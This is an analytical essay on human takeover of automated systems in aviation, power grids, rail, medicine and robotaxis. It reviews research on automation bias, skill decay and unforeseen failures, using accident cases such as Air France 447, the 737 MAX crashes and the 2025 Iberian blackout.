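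How quickly drivers take over is also a poor measure of how well they do it. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers to harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. A more dangerous situation could produce both quick reactions and crashes, so this link does not show that one causes the other. Greater urgency goes with faster takeovers in Zhang's data but slower ones in the later review. A rule that simply gave drivers a fixed time to respond, such as four seconds, would therefore have a weak basis.

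The averages probably overstate how well drivers take over. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and in most experiments each person drove under several conditions, often taking over more than once. On a real road, an important takeover may be the driver's first in months. The averages also don't show how many drivers would respond too late.

### Automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events on the gauges and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but missed a few events and gave a few wrong instructions.

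When an automated aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Automation bias includes both missing problems that the machine doesn't flag and following its instructions despite contrary evidence.

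Professionals are also susceptible to misleading AI advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), such advice lowered performance on a professional dermatology task from 0.510 to 0.439, a drop of about 7 points. In an art task for non-experts, the drop was 17 points. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the two groups did different tasks.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which people made a choice, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. When the AI was wrong and contradicted their first choice, people rejected its answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so following it did more good than harm.

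These results are consistent if it matters whether the person or the AI answers first. People who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. An operator whose screen shows a ranked list of causes as soon as the alarm sounds has no answer of their own to compare. An 80% rejection rate, which would still let through one wrong answer in five, is therefore probably too optimistic for a control room.

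Accepting a machine's advice is not always a bias. If software is right 99 times out of 100 and a mistake does little harm, checking every answer wastes time. Checking is worthwhile when the rare mistake could do great harm, as it often could in critical infrastructure. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports on a study whose researchers want organisations to evaluate the algorithm and its users together, when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. That seems right, because a trial in which the AI is always correct cannot reveal automation bias.

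### Skill decay

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had forgotten many of the procedures. Casner and colleagues, who describe this experiment, wanted to know whether pilots who fly constantly but let automation do much of the work also retain their handling skills better than their knowledge of procedures.

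Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, on simulated arrivals. With the autopilot on, the pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. Flying by hand, they missed 23% with the flight director and 15% without it. With so few pilots, these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers judged the pilots rusty but largely competent.

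The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, but none had practised it recently. Four failed to set the correct course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors.

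Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong when an altimeter became faulty, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 followed them until an alarm warned of a stall, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Half the pilots set off the alarm four or more times, and one did so 13 times.

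The experiment was harder than a real flight because the actor-pilot in the other seat carried out orders but had been told not to point out problems, which is a large part of a second pilot's job. The experiment also had no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew without automation, so some of these skills may have been weak from the start.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a much larger test of hand flying, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach without a flight director. The researchers measured how far the pilots strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total experience did.

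This result need not contradict Casner's more favourable verdict, because the two tests used different standards. Casner's pilots failed only if they made an error large enough to matter in operation, whereas the larger test measured every small deviation. Hand-flying skill probably fades, but usually not enough to endanger an otherwise normal flight. The ability to work out where the aircraft is and which instrument to believe appears to fade further.

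### Doctors after a few months with AI

The best-known evidence on how using AI affects people's skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible bowel growths on the doctor's screen. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without the software.

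Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the drop, though. There was no comparison group of centres without the software, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those that used AI. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of cases, below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides skill had changed.

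Three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. If AI was responsible, the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. That would be closer to falling vigilance than to skill decay, and might be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to look for the same effect in control rooms, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect there.

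### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

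The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned, which happened within about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

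The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so lack of vigilance does not explain this. They did not understand the aircraft's condition and had too little relevant practice. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in hand flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The aircraft's systems also made it harder for the pilots to take over. The stall warning depended on valid airspeed data, and the computers rejected the data when the measured speed became very low. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, at times displaying commands to pitch up.

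Air France 447 suggests that the difficulty Casner found in the laboratory also occurs in real flights. In both cases, the pilots knew something was wrong but had trouble deciding what to believe. The accident does not show that pilots generally fail such takeovers, because crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely.

### AI advice in control rooms

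Experiments on AI advice in the control rooms of energy and transport systems are few and small. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most informative, which used the same simulated formaldehyde plant as Abbas's experiment. The researchers divided 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups with increasing support: no extra help, a filter for less important alarms, the filter plus on-screen procedures, and both of these plus AI. They analysed the results of 87 participants.

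Comparing the last two groups, with 21 people each, isolates the effect of the AI.

| Fault | What changed when people had AI as well |
|---|---|
| Failed pressure control (simple) | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Failed nitrogen supply (medium) | Faster and more accurate response, fewer alarms, less serious consequences |
| Overheating reactor with a flood of alarms (hard) | More alarms acknowledged, but no other clear gain |

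The AI helped least where an operator would most want help, whereas the plain alarm filter reduced errors in the alarm flood but made no difference to them in the two easier faults. This might matter to a company with a limited budget, although Amazu and colleagues ran dozens of comparisons, a few of which will look significant by chance.

Groups of 21 are also too small to detect many important effects. If AI raised the share of operators who mishandle a fault from 10% to 30%, a trial with 21 people per group would detect the difference only about one time in three. Researchers would need about 60 people per group to detect it four times in five, and few grid companies or nuclear plants can spare that many operators. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues adds little independent evidence, because the two teams share most of their members and probably used some of the same participants.

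For nuclear plants, Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors with a support system that identified the right procedure. More recent research has focused on the software. Cho and Lee note in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) that AI models have become good at diagnosing faults, but there is still little discussion of how to present their diagnoses to operators.

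*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in power grid control rooms as "still in its infancy" and names a tool called GridOptions as one of the first in use. The AI4REALNET project has since demonstrated its approach for grids, railways and air traffic, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A demonstration can show that the software works in all three fields, but not how often operators catch its mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) is about assessing the AI agents themselves within a regulated framework.

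Some evidence on automation comes from rail, though it does not cover AI advice. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied grade 2 automatic train operation, which keeps a driver in the cab. In a Dutch simulation with drivers and controllers working together, the controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing traffic-management system and procedures. The report also warns that drivers will become bored, tired and less skilled, but this warning is based on a desk analysis of tasks on Swedish railways, not on tests of drivers.

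### When automation is worth the loss of skill

Automation can be worth these losses if it prevents enough takeovers. The balance is:

**accidents per year = takeovers needed per year × probability that one fails + accidents the automation itself causes**

This example uses an invented control centre and leaves out the last term for now. When people run the system by hand, an operator has to act to prevent an accident ten times a year. The operators are in good practice and fail one time in a hundred. Automation then takes over most of these situations, leaving the operators one every two years.

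| | Takeovers needed per year | Probability that one fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Automated | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Automated, with decayed skill | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In the middle row, operators are ten times as likely to fail as they were without automation, but there are half as many accidents. In the bottom row, their skill has decayed further, and there are 50% more accidents than without automation. The number of accidents is the same with and without automation when the operators' failure probability is 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20.

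People who want machines to do more of the safety work and people who think safety depends on humans can therefore both be right, about different systems. If the automation needed help only once in 20 years, the control centre would have at most 0.05 accidents a year even if every takeover failed. Driverless metros and train protection are probably close to this case, since they can usually stop the train. If the automation needed help twice a year, the break-even probability would be only 0.05, and a modest loss of skill could cancel the benefit. An aircraft whose pilots have to take over during a confusing failure at 35,000 feet is closer to this second case.

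Better automation does not always make a system safer, because fewer takeovers also give operators less practice. Halving the number of takeovers reduces accidents only if each takeover becomes less than twice as likely to fail.

The last term makes the test stricter. If the automation in this example itself caused one accident every 25 years, or 0.04 a year, the break-even probability would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. The Washington metro crash, in which the control system failed to detect a stationary train, was largely this kind of accident.

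Experimental results can't go straight into the formula because they measure something else. For example, 15 of Casner's 16 pilots reached the stall warning, which is not the same as crashing. A company that wants the numbers for its own system has to count how often its operators actually take over and test them in realistic failures. Many companies already have the records and simulators to do both.

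### What has been shown to help

Researchers have tested several remedies, nearly always by their effect on performance in a simulator, since accidents are too rare to measure.

**Manual practice** is well supported for the skills that people actually practise. Recent flying seems to have mattered more than experience for the long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles*, and the researchers suggest extra training or mixing long-haul and short-haul work. But of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, while only two switched off both. Pilots who follow a flight director practise controlling the aircraft by hand, but the machine still works out where to go. Casner and colleagues therefore recommend flying from the basic instruments and practising navigation and diagnosis more often.

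Company policy can limit how much pilots practise flying by hand. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, reports a complaint at a pilots' safety conference that airlines expect crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by flying it manually, but normally require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

**Simulators** let people practise failures too dangerous to create on purpose. However, the seven pilots in Casner's experiment who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn the exercise rather than the general skill. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and colleagues, 2018) tested varied and unpredictable simulator training as a way round this. Pilots trained this way coped better with a later surprise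 than pilots who had practised in a predictable order. At the conference Rosenkrans covered, David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, similarly recommended that pilots practise handling a cascade of events, not just single faults.

Training can also reduce automation bias, though it does not eliminate it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this in a simulated process plant. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only warned that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. About a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one.

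Partial automation leaves people with some of the work, and its value depends on which part they do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulated system with different divisions of work. They did best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out at least some of the actions themselves. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) similarly found across 18 experiments that more automation improved routine performance but made failures harder to handle, especially when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information.

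That helps to explain the trouble with grade 2 metros, where the driver has little driving to do. A grid operator who chooses between remedies that software has analysed keeps much more of the skill needed to take over.

**Independent judgment** specifically counters automation bias. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary advice with an arrangement where a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, much less often than people receiving advice did, yet the arrangement was more accurate overall. It is hard to copy in a control room with one operator on a night shift, but that operator could still enter a likely cause before the software displays its own, if the fault allows the extra half-minute.

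**Earlier warnings** give people more time to work out what is happening and take over. Zhang and colleagues summarise reviews which concluded that 7 seconds' warning is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds is probably enough. An audible or vibrating warning works better than a light that the driver may not be looking at. In Amazu's simulated plant, much of the AI's benefit in the two easier faults probably came from detecting the problem early, which let students act before alarms built up. But a system can give an early warning only if it detects that it is approaching its limits. A car can do this for roadworks marked on its map, but not for a hazard that its sensors miss and its designers never considered.

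## What happens in situations the designers did not foresee?

When a system reaches a limit its designers did not know about, someone has to work out a response that no procedure covers. People who think safety depends on humans see these moments as the best reason to keep humans involved. People who favour machines reply that such moments are too rare to outweigh the ordinary accidents that machines prevent. Some of them also expect AI to improvise as well as people do, which no earlier automation could.

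Engineers have usually imagined the kind of event that is later called unforeseen. They know that engines burst, alarm software crashes and traffic lights go dark. In most of the cases below, they had planned for the fault itself but not for its size, the other faults that came with it, or how it would look to the people dealing with it.

### Assumptions that nobody chose

The sociologist Stian Antonsen, one of the editors of *Safety in the Digital Age*, thinks that AI makes this problem worse. He starts from the work of fellow sociologist John Downer, who studies why well-tested technology still fails. Every design rests on assumptions about the world, and no test can include all the conditions the technology will encounter. Some accidents therefore happen because the engineers' knowledge was wrong, even though they did their work properly. Downer calls these epistemic accidents.

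His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Many tiny fatigue cracks had joined up along a row of rivets, which the accepted tests of fuselage strength had not allowed for. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft on Maui.

Machine learning adds assumptions that are harder to find, because the program may learn a pattern that nobody intended. Antonsen describes a 2016 project that tried to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The criminals' pictures came from the police and the rest were ordinary photographs, so the program mostly learned to detect smiles.

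The model that detects failing compressor bearings by sound could go wrong in the same way. Suppose most of its recordings of failing bearings came from one cold winter. It may have learned what a cold compressor sounds like, in which case it would still score well on other recordings from that winter but miss a bearing that fails in July. An engineer who writes a rule about vibration can usually list the rule's assumptions, but nobody chose the model's assumption about temperature, so nobody has a reason to test it.

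Antonsen concludes that AI replaces one form of human fallibility with another. He adds that high-risk industries normally check important decisions twice, which is difficult if nobody can follow how a machine reached them. He also thinks people will remain necessary because common sense lets them make good guesses from incomplete information in rare situations.

His point about hidden assumptions still holds. His 2022 claim that AI had no common sense is outdated, because general models can now reason about situations nobody described to them beforehand. People also have unexamined assumptions. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, assumed that an unlit indicator light meant a closed valve.

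### People who recovered

On 4 November 2010, about four minutes after a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Pieces tore through the wing and cut fuel lines, hydraulic pipes and hundreds of wires. The designers had analysed what a bursting engine might do, but according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the damage went beyond their analysis.

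The monitoring system displayed dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure. The autopilot held the aircraft steady while the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. The crew doubted that the fuel pipes were intact, so they did not follow the instruction to move fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft.

The program that calculates landing distance at first returned no result for an aircraft in this condition. Two of the pilots removed the inputs for a wet runway because they knew the runway in Singapore was dry, and the program then predicted a stop with about 100 metres to spare. The captain tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. The crew landed an hour and three quarters after the failure. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down, so the crew kept the passengers on board until firefighters had reduced the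 danger, and nobody was hurt.

This is about as good as human adaptation gets, but the crew had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because an examiner was assessing the captain and a second examiner was supervising the first. The flight-control computers also kept the badly damaged aircraft easy enough to fly that the pilots had time to think.

On 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity company in Ukraine watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. Attackers had entered the networks of three regional companies months earlier through infected email attachments, and had stolen passwords for remote access. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also erased software on control-room computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to substations, and flooded a call centre so that customers could not get through.

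The operators could see what was happening but could not stop it from their desks. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, although the companies ran parts of their networks by hand for months afterwards.

Restoring power by hand worked in Ukraine because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. The crews were doing familiar work and hardly had to improvise, so the case is better evidence for keeping a manual fallback than for human ingenuity. A company that had got rid of the controls or the crews, reasonably enough, because it hadn't needed them for years would have taken longer to restore power.

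### Automation that misled people

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation created the emergency. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. As on Air France 447, one bad measurement set off several alarms. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the co-pilot's. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the co-pilot, who pressed the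 switch for shorter periods. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail surface, adjusted the surface by hand and flew on to Jakarta.

Boeing then told airlines to use those cut-off switches. In Ethiopia in March 2019 a second crew followed this instruction, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died.

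Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had simulated the movement in tests without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The designers had considered the failure but misjudged how confusing it would be.

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14. Nothing on the operators' screens showed this, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies telephoned about strange readings, but the operators doubted the reports because they saw no alarms. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed, and restarted them, but did not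 tell the control room that the alarms were not working. The regional coordinator could not help much. Its own analysis software was out of use for much of the afternoon because someone had forgotten to switch its automatic mode back on.

At about 16:06 another major line disconnected. The line had no short circuit, but its protective relay followed fixed logic that treated a heavy current at low voltage as a short circuit. Over the next seven minutes the failure spread through eight American states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

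The joint American and Canadian task force concluded that operators could have prevented the blackout from spreading by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line went out of service. They had about an hour to do this but saw no reason to.

### Half a minute in Spain

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power and voltage on Spain's grid began swinging back and forth. Operators at the national grid company reconnected lines to strengthen the network, cut exports to France and changed the settings of a direct-current link across the border. This calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, because long lines that carry little power tend to push voltage up. The operators asked for another gas-fired power station to start in the south, where it could help hold the voltage down, but the quickest one available needed about an hour and a half to start.

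Just before 12:33 a group of generators in Granada disconnected, and others soon followed. A power station can hold voltage down as well as supply energy, but its protection disconnects it if the voltage rises too far. Each disconnection removed some of the remaining voltage control, so the voltage rose further and more power stations disconnected. About half a minute after the first disconnection, mainland Spain and Portugal had no power.

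Nobody could have stepped in during that half-minute. An expert panel of Europe's grid operators described the blackout as the continent's first from a cascade of high voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry looked mainly at earlier events. Too little equipment was available to control voltage that day, and some power stations did less to control it than they should have. Under Spain's rules, most wind and solar plants kept to a fixed setting and did not respond to voltage, although many were technically able to.

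People mattered again during the recovery. Operators restarted the grid from hydroelectric stations and the links with France and Morocco, and reconnected its separate parts overnight. By early the next morning nearly everyone had power.

| Event | What people could see | Time to act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 32 | Dozens of fault messages | Nearly two hours | Test the aircraft, and reject instructions that made no sense |
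| Ukraine | Breakers opening on screen | Hours | Close the breakers by hand |
| 737 MAX | Several alarms, with the cause hidden | Minutes | Switch off the motor, if they recognised the fault early |
| North America | Screens without alarms | About an hour | Cut off demand |
| Spain and Portugal | Swings and rising voltage | Half an hour, then seconds | Steady the swings, then nothing |

The people who recovered had time and a working way to act, and they could at least see that something had gone badly wrong. Where any of these was missing, people failed to recover. These conditions may explain the outcomes as well as differences in skill do.

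### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

More recent evidence comes from a system that relies heavily on machine learning. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage cut power to nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark junction as one where every driver must stop before crossing, and they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before they go. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology. But the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting in the road.

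A backlog like this builds up quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut brings in 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait half an hour for an answer.

The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mary Ellen Carroll of the emergency management department told a hearing that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* mentions one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with this harm because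 stationary cars caused it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. Asking a person to confirm is a sensible precaution at one dark junction, but it caused the problem when junctions across a large part of the city went dark together.

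Waymo staff can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars need not ask for help at traffic lights that have lost power, a company manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This gives people less to do, but people still had to recognise that the rule was wrong and change it, which the cars could not do.

It is unclear how well the remedy will work in other emergencies. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car that has lost its connection cannot receive an instruction about the outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that an earthquake or flood could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Some of the cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order,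 which is hard if staff handle each car separately. Police and firefighters had to move many of the cars, and both the city and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on these responders. KQED reports another traffic breakdown involving Waymo on 4 July 2026.

### Two pilots, one resting, or one alone

NASA and the FAA tested how smaller crews cope, which an accident report cannot establish because it describes only one crew. Eighteen pairs of airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver towards Albuquerque over two days. In some runs, both pilots were at the controls. In others, the captain was resting, cut off from the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the co-pilot needed him. In the rest, one pilot flew alone.

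The researchers tested six failures: false airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft, a runaway rudder control, and the loss of both main generators. Only some came with a warning, and two of the six left the pilots without an autopilot. Six crews of each type faced each failure that has detailed published results.

| Result | Both pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
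|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Generator failure: flew to the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Generator failure: workload of the pilot flying, out of 100 | 64 | 65 | 74 |

The hydraulic leak was the easier of the two because the aircraft still had one working autopilot, and every crew landed safely at Albuquerque. But *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes two lone pilots who lost track of what the aircraft was doing while they dealt with the fault. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other was busy with checklists for nearly ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with nobody actively flying it, though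 the descent happened to follow the cleared route. For the crews with a resting captain, most of the delay in starting the checklist came from the two minutes he had to stay away.

The generator failure was much harder. The backup generator was already out of service, so the pilots relied on a battery that would last at least 30 minutes. They had to fly by hand, at night and in bad weather, without a flight director. A checklist covers the loss of both generators, but Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that another 18 warning lights come on that the main checklist does not cover. The crew must work out which of them matter. This is close to a situation the designers did not foresee, although each part was known.

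All six lone pilots turned back to Denver, which had thunderstorms and cloud down to 500 feet, without asking about the weather elsewhere. Half of the full crews found Grand Junction, where the cloud base was 10,000 feet. In two early runs the controller failed to mention Grand Junction when he should have, which may have made the difference larger or smaller. One crew with a resting captain flew to Santa Fe, which took 48 minutes, although the battery was guaranteed for only 30.

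One pilot flying alone forgot to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140. A crew whose captain had been resting hit the runway harder than the aircraft was designed to withstand. Both aircraft ran off the side of the runway before the pilots steered them back onto it.

Having two pilots did not guarantee that a crew would understand the problem. After the generators failed, 17 of the 18 crews lost cabin pressure. To restore it, they first had to restart an air-conditioning unit, and no crew of any size worked this out.

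According to Werfelman (2018) in *Cutting Back?*, every crew landed safely in all six failures, even with one pilot, but lone pilots dropped tasks when overloaded and made more errors than crews with a resting captain. At least one of these landings left the runway, so "safe" seems too strong a word for it. The samples are also small. If six lone pilots survive a failure, the true chance of a crash could still be as high as 39%.

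The experiment is still good evidence that removing a pilot from a cockpit built for two makes failures harder to handle. It is weaker evidence about a cockpit designed for one, because nothing replaced the missing pilot. Etherington and colleagues point out that this 737 lacks the interactive checklists and system diagrams common on newer aircraft, which would probably have made the generator failure much easier to handle.

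### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller step than having only one pilot on board. On long flights, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other slept, for up to two and a half hours including time to wake up. Current European guidance limits a pilot's nap on duty to 45 minutes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned researchers from Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether the proposal could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

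Nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. While one pilot was out of the cockpit, the other faced two hydraulic faults in succession. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports that the pilots flying carried out the prescribed actions correctly, but three of the nine rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first fault. In a separate scenario with a sick passenger, a pilot chose to divert to a closed airport and noticed the mistake only when he explained the plan to his returning colleague.

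The trial also produced some evidence in favour of automation. Several pilots thought the A350's automation had made the double failure manageable, and that the same failure would have been very hard to handle on an older Airbus.

In the project's main conclusions, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found that one pilot in cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as two. They gave several reasons:

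- **Illness.** In a simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available instrument detects as many kinds of incapacitation as a colleague can. A system that watches for odd control inputs would be slow in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods.
- **Fatigue.** In another simulator trial, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
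- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand and put on a mask.
- **Cross-checking.** Software can check some predictable tasks, but nothing yet replaces a second pilot who questions a decision.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots need one a little more than every two hours on average, which is less than the proposed solo stretch.

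The clearest data on pilot illness come from American accident records from 1980 to 1989, cited by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines it happened 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. These counts cannot give the risk per flight, but they show how a second pilot protects a flight when the other is incapacitated.

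Most of these reasons concern foreseeable events. Only cross-checking applies directly to unforeseen ones, because a second person may notice that the first has misunderstood the situation.

Finding that equal safety cannot be demonstrated is also a weaker result than finding that the arrangement is less safe. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they are planning, so the study could not judge them. EASA states that its conclusion is based on the current cockpit. It thinks a "smart cockpit", which would monitor the pilot's alertness and reduce the workload, might justify revisiting the question in the longer term. It wants manufacturers to prove such equipment on flights with two pilots first. This is sensible because a second pilot can catch the equipment's mistakes while people are still learning what kinds it makes.

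### Would current AI have done better?

Famous cases cannot establish how often people or machines cope with surprises. Suppose people face 100 surprises and handle 90 of them. Investigators write long reports on the ten failures, and perhaps two of the successes become well known. Someone who knows only those 12 cases would conclude that people succeed one time in six. Famous cases can also overstate how well people cope compared with automation, if pilots' unions retell the rescues and nobody publishes the faults that automation handled without anyone noticing.

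The automation in the five accidents and blackouts also used fixed logic, and no learned model had a central role. A current general-purpose AI model might well have helped in Ohio. Given the telephone calls and the alarm log, it could have detected that several companies were reporting trouble while FirstEnergy's alarms were silent. On the A380, it could have sorted the fault messages in seconds.

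The other cases called for manual work or conventional automation rather than more intelligence. Attackers controlled the computers in Ukraine, so somebody had to go to the substations. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, which takes a few lines of fixed logic. In Spain, automatic voltage control at more power stations would probably have helped more than a brilliant adviser in the control room.

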